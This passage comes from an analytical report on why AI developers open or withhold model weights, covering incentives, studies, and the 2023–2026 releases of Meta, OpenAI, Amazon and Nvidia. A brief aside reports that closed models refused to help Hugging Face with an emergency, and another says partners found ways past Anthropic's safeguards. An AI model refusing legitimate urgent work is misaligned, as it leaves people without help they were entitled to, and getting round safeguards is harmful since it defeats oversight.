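| Cloud company | Rented computers | Customers run the free model on its machines | Fees from its own closed models; some hosting goes to rival clouds |
| Seller of model access | Subscriptions and fees per request | Wider adoption and outside improvements | The fees |
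| Nonprofit | Grants and donations | Publishing is part of its purpose | Little income, though a scandal could drive donors away |

One person interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought startups were unlikely to publish their models because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have". Big companies have other services to sell. This makes sense, but Moonshot and Mistral are much smaller than Google and publish their strongest models. The remark applies better to a startup that already has paying customers than to one still trying to get noticed.

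Investors made a similar distinction when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Taboga compared closing prices on July 15 and July 17, 2026. Shares in Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that depend heavily on their models, fell 35.1 and 17.1 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong models but have large businesses around them, lost only 0.7 and 1.3 percent, and Xiaomi gained 3.9 percent.

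These are raw price changes, and other news moved markets on the same days, including earnings reports and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot also had not yet published the weights, so investors may have been reacting more to a strong new competitor than to an open one. Still, the pattern supports the idea that a company with something else to sell is less threatened by cheap models.

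Chip makers can even gain from models that are cheaper to run. Investors sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1, but the company's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion in early 2026, as Taboga notes. R1 didn't cause all that growth, but people kept buying chips after models became cheaper to run.

### Where framing enters

Public argument has little direct effect on chip prices or how many people pay for Claude. It mainly affects four other things.

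When a company decides whether to publish a model, one factor is the chance that people will blame the company for misuse. A fraud committed with a downloaded model is a minor crime story if the public regards open models as ordinary software. But if senators have spent a year calling these models a gift to criminals, the same fraud confirms their warning, and reporters will want to know who published the model.

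A company deciding whether to publish a model also considers the expected cost of new rules. A bill can affect this cost without becoming law. While California's SB 1047 was before the governor, developers of large open models had to allow for the possibility that he would sign it. Closed models face rules too, so the decision depends on how much more the rules would cost the company if it published. In 2026 the federal government restricted two closed models from Anthropic and reportedly left open models out of its testing framework. A company that expected this to continue could see publishing as a way to avoid regulation.

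Credit from customers and officials encourages a company to publish. In September 2025 Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said that "a truly open model can promote competition", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). A company seeking government contracts or worried about an antitrust case has reason to value such praise, even though it doesn't pay for training a model. Customers also respond to reputation. Banks, hospitals and public agencies need to show that they handle data properly and that a supplier will answer for mistakes. A purchasing manager can justify choosing an open model more easily if colleagues have heard that such models keep data in-house than if they have heard that the models are unsafe.

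Staff and investors also influence the decision to publish. Some researchers would leave a laboratory that never let them publish, and others would object to releasing a model they considered dangerous. Outsiders seldom see these arguments, so it is hard to know how often they change a decision. It is easier to tell what investors want. Axios reported in July 2026 that investors were increasingly interested in an American open model as strong as the Chinese ones, although open models are harder to make money from than closed ones sold by the query. The China frame can therefore help a startup raise money for a model that would otherwise look like a poor investment.

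### Blame for publishing and blame for withholding

When somebody uses a published model to cause harm, there is a victim, a date and often a well-known model involved. Reporters can interview the victim, and a senator can write to the company's chief executive. When a company keeps a useful model private, the people it would have helped don't know who they are. A clinic that would have used it to build a better translation tool keeps using the old one. Nobody can show that the model would have made the difference, and the company usually hasn't announced anything for people to complain about.

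People also tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than harm from a failure to act. A release is plainly an action, while leaving a file on a private server hardly looks like a decision.

Public blame is often clearer than the facts about who is responsible. Casper and colleagues note that open models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. A court may conclude that the person who removed the safeguards is responsible, but the public is more likely to remember the original developer, because few people have heard of the person who modified the model. In 2023, two senators sent Meta a stern letter about LLaMA even though somebody else had leaked the weights.

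Companies do get blamed for withholding when people know what is being withheld. Researchers criticised OpenAI when it held back the full GPT-2. Hugging Face had a record of closed models refusing to help with its emergency, so it could complain about them. But hardly anyone can criticise a laboratory for not publishing a model it has never mentioned.

This imbalance pushes a cautious manager towards keeping models closed, even where publishing would do more good than harm. Competition with China has corrected this a little. When people compare the best American open model with the best Chinese one, they notice that an American model is missing, and politicians and investors can ask why nobody has published it. The correction is crude, though, because the comparison doesn't show whether the missing model would be safe.

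### An illustrative rule

A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Publish if

E − R − pB − qK > 0

E is what the company gains by publishing, including goodwill, and R is the revenue it loses. The chance that people blame it for misuse is p, and B is what that blame would cost. The chance of a costly rule that applies because the company published is q, and K is the cost of complying. The amounts below are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

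| Case | E | R | pB | qK | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | +10 |
| Blame and rules become twice as likely | 100 | 60 | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −20 |
| The same, with 25 more in goodwill | 125 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +5 |
| Chip maker with little model revenue | 100 | 5 | 40 | 20 | +35 |
| Leading seller of model access, no blame or rules | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

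The company in the first row publishes, but it would keep the model closed if the chance of blame rose from 5 percent to above 7.5 percent. The chip maker publishes even when both dangers double. The leading seller keeps its model closed even when neither danger exists, and would publish only if officials offered it goodwill worth more than 50. Framing therefore changes the decision only when the business reasons for and against publishing are nearly equal.

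A competitor can move a company to the margin, where publishing and withholding a model are worth about the same. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model about as good as the leading seller's, and customers start to leave. The seller's R might fall from 150 to 60, because publishing can't take away revenue it has already lost. At the original levels of blame and regulation, publishing would then be worth +10, so the competitor would have affected the decision more than any speech about openness.

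The rule considers only two choices, but a company can also publish a smaller model, wait six months or write a restrictive licence. The rule also treats the risks as separate, although a scandal that brings blame makes a new law more likely. Most importantly, it counts harm to other people only if somebody blames the company for it. A developer would subtract more if it cared about the harm itself, and add more if it cared about the benefit to strangers.

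### What economic models add

Economists have studied the business side of this decision in more detail and mostly find that a company has less reason to make a model open-source when the model is stronger.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then pays to adapt the model for a particular use. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper and shifts hosting costs to the second company, while the developer loses its share of the revenue but gains reputation. The developer of a weak model often chooses partial openness because it needs the other company's improvements. As the model gets stronger, the developer tends to close it completely, even if the reputational gain is larger, because it can earn enough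 from subscriptions and licences without help.

This mathematical model also includes a regulatory penalty, but on developers that keep their AI models closed. Qiu and colleagues had in mind laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. Such laws give companies a reason to publish, the opposite of K in the illustrative rule. If the second company adds little to the AI model's performance, the penalty needed to make the developer publish the model rises in proportion to its initial performance. The developer of a leading model may therefore stay closed and accept a penalty that would persuade the developer of a weak one to publish.

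Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate the incentives from real releases. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, such as its licence and how much the developer disclosed about the training data, and counted how many outside developers built on it each month.

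By one estimate, the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. Of the four main owners, only Qwen had a clear short-term gain. The remaining benefits came later, when a larger community of users helped the owner build a better next model. An extra hundred outside developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scored 0.169.

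Jamison and Yu's figures also suggest that openness attracts fewer extra users as a model improves. The estimated effect falls to zero at a quality score of about 0.43, and the best model in the sample scored 0.575. Their explanation is that the strongest models are too large for most people to run on their own machines, so downloadable weights are less useful.

The estimate of long-term value warrants some caution. Jamison and Yu assume that each owner chose the degree of openness that served it best, then work out how large the future reward must have been to justify that choice. If Meta published partly to please recruits or officials, some of what they estimate as future value from users could reflect that motive instead. They also left out companies that publish nothing, so the study can't show what would persuade Anthropic to open a model.

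Xu and colleagues explain why a developer might be only partly open. In their mathematical model, a customer builds an application on one developer's AI model and gets better at using it before a rival model arrives. If the customer learns little that ties it to the first model, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns somewhat more, the developer still charges a high fee but discloses less, because published tools and methods would also make the rival's model easier to adopt. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer can cut its fee and disclose more again, because that experience is enough to keep the customer.

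A developer may therefore choose more openness out of generosity or confidence, or because it has given up on keeping a customer. A law requiring full openness could backfire, because the developer might abandon its low-fee strategy and raise the price. "Openness" in this work includes documentation and tools as well as weights, so the results do not apply directly to the decision whether to publish a model.

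None of these three studies estimates how much being blamed for misuse harms a company. They support the claim that lost revenue keeps the strongest models closed, but claims about how framing affects the remaining cases still rest on reasoning and the histories of particular companies.

### What the bond market reacted to

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (January 2026) bears less directly on a company's decision. In it, Björkegren tracked interest rates on American government bonds around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, from late 2022 to August 2025. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates fell around major releases, but nearly all the models in it were closed.

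Björkegren looked at the 15 trading days before and after each model release. Around closed releases, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points compared with its trend, while around open releases it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. When he pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out. He found no similar split between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese open models and others.

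The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, as did the fall around closed ones. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the trend. Attributing any of this to the releases also requires assuming that companies did not happen to publish open and closed models when rates were already moving differently.

Investors may expect open models to lead many ordinary companies to borrow money to build their own AI systems, which would raise interest rates. They may also expect faster growth or greater danger. The data fit several such explanations, and Björkegren does not choose between them.

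The study has almost no bearing on whether a developer should publish. A change in government bond yields affects borrowers throughout the economy, so it gives Meta or OpenAI no particular reason to open or close a model. Share prices would be more relevant because they reflect what investors expect a given company to earn. Björkegren found hints that shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too imprecise to rely on. Most of them would also show how other companies' releases affected a company such as Microsoft, not how the publishing company benefited. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during the period, so the study could not measure investors' reactions to their choices.

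## What companies did when the framing changed

If public argument affects what companies publish, some of their decisions should follow a change in framing and be hard to explain by money or competition. The most useful events for testing this changed the argument but not the market, such as a critical letter from senators or a White House plan supporting open-source AI. The release of a strong Chinese model is a poor test because it changes both at the same time.

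Meta provides the most evidence. It has published some strong models and withheld others, and Mark Zuckerberg has explained his reasons at length several times.

### Meta from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta published Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, six weeks after two senators wrote to the company criticising the leak of LLaMA. Almost anyone could download the new model and build a business on it, but its acceptable-use policy banned using it for crime or warfare (Confino, 2023). The senators' letter plainly did not make Meta more reluctant to publish. It may have encouraged the company to add the policy, though Meta's lawyers would probably have wanted one anyway.

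Meta could ignore the criticism because it had little revenue at stake. It sold advertising, and Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for a company that sells access to its models. Under the decision rule described earlier, with lost revenue close to zero, even a fairly large risk of blame would not have changed Meta's decision to release it.

Zuckerberg made his fullest defence of openness in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He wrote that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let society use the technology more safely. According to Time's summary, he also argued that governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals and can therefore keep them in check, as long as everyone has similar models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on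 AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use Llama for repression.

Zuckerberg also made a commercial argument in the essay, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes. He expected AI to stay so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage over the next best models". That is true for a mid-ranked company but less true for a leader, which Meta hoped to become.

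Meta released Llama 3.1 while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, but the bill would not have covered the model. Training the largest version took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, well below the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The release is therefore weak evidence of how Meta responds to the threat of regulation.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. On July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The White House had praised open models in its Action Plan only a week earlier, so official encouragement was probably not driving Meta's policy.

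Zuckerberg's safety concern was not entirely new. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish. But in July 2025 Meta had nothing close to superintelligence. The poor reception of its Llama 4 that spring had led the company to change its strategy, according to To Vima. Meta had also just spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

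The new team's purpose suggests a commercial explanation. Meta began to favour proprietary models it could charge people to use, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Zuckerberg may well have believed what he wrote about safety, but Meta also had an expensive new laboratory to pay for.

### Meta's closed and open models of 2026

Meta's releases in 2026 are easiest to follow in order.

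| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API for developers |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the first Muse Spark as a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. Meta's shares jumped 6 percent that day. Other news can move a share price, but investors did not punish the company for keeping the model closed. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought the more candid explanation for the closed release was that a company trying to catch up doesn't want to show rivals its methods.

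By July, Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 to developers through an API, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Selling access to the model undermined his 2024 argument, because publishing its weights would let other companies sell it too.

On August 10, Meta resumed publishing with Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark that can run on a laptop. The company also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, relies on two frames, the concentration of power and competition with China. He wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. In an interview published the same day, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026),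 he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific dangers other people were discussing.

These frames were popular in Washington at the time. The administration was alarmed by Kimi K3, the industry letter was two weeks old, and officials had just left open models out of their testing framework. The radio station WDEZ mentioned the administration's assurance to developers in its report on Meta's announcement. The timing is consistent with framing having influenced Meta, but Meta had already said in April that it hoped to open later versions, and Axios reported that month that the company planned to resume open releases. The events of July and August may have affected the release date or the essay's wording, but the plan came before them.

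Zuckerberg was also trying to influence the framing. He asked Washington not to restrict foreign open models, to protect the right to distill, and to ease restrictions on training data that he said put American developers at a disadvantage. The last two would benefit Meta as a developer, whatever their effect on the country. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) suggests the release was also an attempt to regain momentum, reassure investors and give Meta a political argument for government support. On that reading, Meta published the models partly to change what officials thought, which reverses the usual assumption that framing affects what developers publish.

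Over the next two months, Meta avoided committing to publish its new models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3. When it launched Muse Wonder, Meta again declined to say, though Wang insisted that "we're still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Three days later, Meta published Muse Spark Open, and Wang finally said that the company would generally not open its most powerful models, for reasons of "both safety and capabilities".

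"Capabilities" is ambiguous here. Wang could have meant that very capable models are dangerous to publish, in which case he gave the same reason twice. He could also have meant that they are too valuable to give away.

The choice of model fits the second meaning at least as well. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks that Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on a common index by only about one point. If so, Meta kept its August promise, but by October it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the open model was no longer its best. Customers who wanted the strongest Meta model still had to pay for it.

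*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts Wang's policy with Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Zuckerberg's essay warned against laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, and Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. But he also argued that giving people the technology was the way to prevent centralisation, and with a closed model, Meta still sets the terms on which people can use it.

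Meta's licensing is further evidence, since it released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence but Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms". Lambert reports that companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in their products, and that products using it must display "Built with Muse". Similar terms apply to the model's outputs, so a developer who trains another model on them could face legal trouble. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

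If Meta mainly wanted American models to become the world's standard, a permissive licence would have served it better. Muse Spark Open is weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Lambert considers complicated licences an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back users. Such licences make more sense for a company that wants a share of what large hosts earn from its model. But Lambert points out that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so a company like Meta can gain from publishing an American model even when it is not the best.

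European law is another possible explanation. The AI Act's exemption for free and open models does not cover those that pose a systemic risk, and Constantin observes that Meta's policy follows the same division. The exemption would be a good reason to publish Muse Glimmer. It explains Muse Spark Open less well, because large companies need permission to use that model, so it may not count as free and open.

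The safety frame probably affected how Meta published. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cites the particular risks of open weights as the reason for the model's additional safety training. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them. These are real changes in procedure, and they are a much smaller sacrifice for Meta than keeping a model private.

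### OpenAI's return to open weights

At first sight, OpenAI's return to publishing open weights fits a change in framing better than anything Meta did. Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a public Q&A on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing course was not its highest priority.

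On March 31, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. He postponed it twice, the second time in July, when he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because nobody could take the weights back after publication. On August 5, thirteen days after the White House released its Action Plan, OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes under a permissive licence. Altman presented it as part of "an open AI stack created in the United States".

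OpenAI had announced its decision almost four months before the plan, so the plan cannot have prompted it. At most, the plan influenced the patriotic wording. R1 is a more plausible cause, but it changed two things at once. It embarrassed an American company with "open" in its name, and it gave OpenAI's customers a free alternative to o1, which left OpenAI with less to lose by giving away a model of its own.

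OpenAI also limited what it gave up. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. Altman's remark about history, taken literally, might have suggested a larger change. OpenAI did roughly what one would expect from a company that wanted goodwill, outside developers and an answer to DeepSeek without hurting its main product.

The July postponement is harder to explain by money alone. Delays cost money, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it. But the delay also brought the release close to the launch of GPT-5, which would have suited OpenAI if it wanted a stronger paid model ready. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

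### OpenAI's two messages in July 2026

In the week of July 20, 2026, OpenAI warned policymakers about powerful open models and then signed the industry letter defending them. Its spokesperson reconciled the two messages by saying that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, manage risks and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders. Axios noted that OpenAI had not explained how such a framework would work. Without those details, the statement would be consistent with almost any policy on open models.

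The two messages differed most on distillation. OpenAI had warned against it, while the letter's signatories defended it as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising passage in the letter. The signatories left room to condemn unlawful copying, so OpenAI could sign without withdrawing its complaint. Still, it was unusual for a company to endorse this defense while accusing competitors of distilling its models.

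In a third letter, on July 28, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The people who decide what OpenAI publishes evidently differ in what they worry about, and a company's signature on a letter shows only which position the company found useful to take.

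Neither of OpenAI's own messages committed it to publish or withhold a model, so the events of July 2026 are better evidence of its public relations than of its release policy. By then it had commercial reasons to hedge. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to prove they could make money. Cheap open models could reduce their profits, but OpenAI gave up nothing by signing, and it also had customers and officials who liked open models.

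### Counting Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic has never published a model's weights, so there is no policy change to explain. The argument about Anthropic is whether its warnings changed what the government did.

In June 2026, the *Financial Times* compared what Anthropic and OpenAI had said in public that year. It covered official statements, social media posts and articles, including those by the two chief executives. Anthropic used terms related to risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Digital Today gives the totals for three of the words:

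| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | About 4 to 1 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | About 13 to 1 |

The difference is too large to dismiss. Someone who read everything both companies published would see the safety frame far more often in Anthropic's material. The rate per 1,000 words adjusts for how much each company wrote, but the totals in the table don't.

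A count doesn't show how the words were used. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April as a model that finds vulnerabilities in software, so some of those 128 uses probably describe what the product does. "Risk" appears both in a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon and in a statement that the risk is low. Advertising a product's safeguards also doesn't necessarily frighten people.

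A count also doesn't measure whether the warnings were accurate or sincere. A company would score high if it honestly reported serious dangers or if it exaggerated them to attract attention. It might score low because it has nothing to worry about or because it prefers not to discuss its worries. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to read a sample of the passages, classify their claims and compare them with test results. They would also need figures for earlier years to show whether either company's language had changed.

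How often a company mentions risk doesn't predict its release policy very well either. OpenAI mentioned risk about one-eighth as often as Anthropic but also kept its best models closed. OpenAI does publish smaller open models, which Anthropic does not, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

### Did the warnings bring on the June restriction?

The *Financial Times* published its count after the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and critics linked the two. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called Dario Amodei's warnings "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he was "reaping what he sowed". Critics argued that Anthropic had told officials for months that its models were dangerous, and that officials eventually believed it.

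Shortly before the restriction, Amodei published a long essay arguing that regulators were moving too slowly. An official who wanted to justify emergency action could cite the developer's own description of the technology, so the warnings probably made the restriction easier to defend.

David Sacks, who defended the restriction, said that trusted partners had found ways to get past the safeguards and that Anthropic "downplayed it", so the government reluctantly stepped in. Axios gives a similar account, in which the White House reported a weakness, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and that dispute triggered the controls. This is nearly the opposite of LeCun's version, in which Anthropic warned too much. Both versions can be partly true, because a company can alarm people about AI in general and then reassure them about its own product.

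There are other possible explanations besides those two. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a Semafor report that the White House was partly worried that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed export controls. The company was also on bad terms with parts of the government. In February, the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two were in court over the designation.

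The timing weakens the argument that Anthropic's warnings led officials to act. Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, and in April it announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, but officials didn't act until June 12. A report of a specific way around the safeguards explains that date much better.

OpenAI's experience is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's account. Two weeks later, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it had warned of danger far less than Anthropic had. Anthropic received a legally binding order rather than a request, so its language or its poor relations with officials may have made its treatment harsher. But the government was evidently willing to hold back a powerful closed model whether or not its developer had talked much about danger.

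LeCun's claim would have real support if internal memos showed that the officials who drafted the order cited Amodei's essays or rejected a milder response because of them. Memos that listed the technical findings but didn't mention Anthropic's public statements would be evidence against it.

### Amazon and Nvidia

When Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, planned to sell access to his company's models by subscription, according to Confino. In December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. The announcement framed the release as part of an international contest by comparing Ergo with Chinese, French and American open models.

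Amazon signed the July letter and released Ergo about four months later. That is little time to plan, train and test a large model, so Amazon had probably begun the work before the dispute in Washington peaked. It could still have decided late whether to publish the model, and demand for an American alternative to Kimi may have encouraged it to do so.

Amazon also has a cloud company's usual business reason to publish open models, and it benefits when other developers publish theirs. Meta, for example, lists an Amazon service among the places where customers can get Muse Spark Open. Ergo, the model Amazon gave away, was well behind the best closed models, so customers with the hardest problems were unlikely to pay a premium for it.

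Nvidia changed its language more than its conduct. In June 2024, it published Nemotron-4 340B and presented it mainly as a tool for generating training data. In December 2025, it began publishing the Nemotron 3 family and released much of the training data and many of the methods along with the weights, which is more than Meta or OpenAI usually provides. These releases came well before officials began discussing limits on Chinese open models.

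In July 2026, Nvidia described open models in terms of security. Its Open Secure AI Alliance, founded with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies, asked for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense". Nvidia also argued that defenders who cannot inspect and run advanced AI on their own machines are at a disadvantage when speed matters most. The Hugging Face break-in, which had become public the week before, was a good example of this.

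In the same announcement, Nvidia acknowledged that "the world needs both closed and open models". That view suits its business, because it sells chips to developers of both. Nvidia would probably have published Nemotron regardless of what senators said, but the public debate gave it a better argument for its existing policy.

### Research papers and transparency

Laboratories can withhold research as well as weights. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers described a tougher review process, and some said the company put a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategically important to generative AI. Google's scientists published the transformer in 2017, but one researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers for general use now.

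According to the report, managers also worried about papers that would make Google's own Gemini look bad beside a competitor. Commercial interest is enough to explain that worry, without any theory about catastrophic misuse. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. A six-month delay is compatible with that commitment, but the best open models have recently taken about six months to catch up with closed ones.

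The official framing was moving toward openness. Three months later, the Action Plan repeated the scientific case for it. If that case had much influence on companies, it would probably show in their publication rules, because a paper gives away less than a finished model and the usual safety argument against open weights applies less strongly to most scientific papers. DeepMind's reported restrictions suggest that competition mattered more.

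Companies have also been disclosing less about the models they sell. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall reflects a harder test, since the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

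Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, although both companies were publishing weights throughout. A company can evidently give away a model while telling the public less about how it made it. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark Open, publishing the weights and a short account of the safety results on October 15 and promising the full evaluation report later. Outsiders who wanted to check Meta's judgment therefore had to wait until after it had released the weights, which it could not undo.

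Public pressure on companies to describe their training data may be weak because few people notice when the description is missing. Voters and senators can understand that a company has released or withheld a model, but a missing description of training data seldom becomes news. A company that leaves it out therefore risks little blame and keeps useful information from its competitors.

### What would separate framing from money

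Two events in this history are the cleanest available tests of framing's effect, because they changed the public argument without a strong new rival model appearing at the same time. Meta published a more widely available model after senators attacked open release in June 2023, and it became more cautious after the White House praised open release in July 2025. Both times, Meta did the opposite of what the framing encouraged and acted broadly in line with its business interests.

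These cases do not prove that framing has no effect. Without the senators' letter, Meta might have published Llama 2 with fewer precautions, and without the Action Plan it might have closed its models sooner. In 2025, Meta was also recovering from a disappointing model and rebuilding its laboratory, which could have outweighed any influence from Washington.

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed the political argument and the market at the same time. OpenAI published open weights within seven months of R1, and Meta and Amazon did so within five months of K3. This timing is consistent with the China frame influencing the companies, but also with an economic explanation, since free models of similar quality had already reduced what they could charge for their own. Two of the three companies were clearly holding back a stronger model for paying customers.

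Framing better explains some details of the releases. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety tests, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, and all the companies began to describe their open models as American or defensive. Most of these steps cost little compared with the revenue from a leading model, so public argument affects them more easily than it affects the decision about which model to publish.

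To measure the effect properly, researchers would need a list of the models that companies finished, including those they kept closed. Jamison and Yu's 95 models are all open, so they aren't enough. For each model, the researchers would record how much the company earned from selling access, how far the model was behind the company's best, and how good the free alternatives were. They could then check whether similar models became more likely to stay closed after an event such as the senators' letter. If companies with little revenue to protect changed their behaviour as much as companies with a lot, framing would be the better explanation.

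Such a study would have few models to work with, and companies do not publish lists of what they withhold. Dated release plans would be more useful in individual cases. Meta said in April 2026 that it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. Without that statement, outsiders could not tell that the idea for its August release predated Kimi K3. If a court case or congressional investigation produced similar records from before and after a political event, they could show that a company changed its mind, and perhaps why.

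## What Americans think of open AI

Public opinion could influence what developers publish by affecting a company's reputation or the politicians who regulate it. Both require people to have an opinion about open models, which pollsters have seldom asked about.

### Polls that asked about open models

The most direct poll question on open AI dates from September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute. Forty-seven percent opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23 percent supported it, and 30 percent took neither side.

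The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, which announced the result, paraphrases the question without quoting it. It says the institute simplified the wording "at a slight cost of technical precision" because few respondents would know what a model's weights are. The loss of precision may have been more than slight. Someone who has only heard of open-source software might picture a program that anyone can inspect, which is much less alarming than a model that anyone can retrain.

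The institute also wants tighter regulation of AI, and it says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion". YouGov did the fieldwork, so there is no particular reason to doubt the percentages, but the institute chose what to ask and which results to put in the headline.

In June 2024 the institute surveyed 1,040 Americans, and TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI. The article gives no figure for this, and it describes open-source AI as companies releasing their source code, which leaves out the weights. It reports that 63 percent wanted to ban exporting powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14 percent disagreed. Anyone who applied that view consistently would also oppose publishing such models, since China could download them. But respondents may have been thinking only of sales.

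The AI Policy Institute asked about exports again in January 2025, this time telling respondents that critics thought controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". Still, 63 percent favoured a ban and 15 percent opposed it (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). Either the threat to open models didn't worry people, or they overlooked it in a long question that also mentioned terrorism, small companies and the price of AI.

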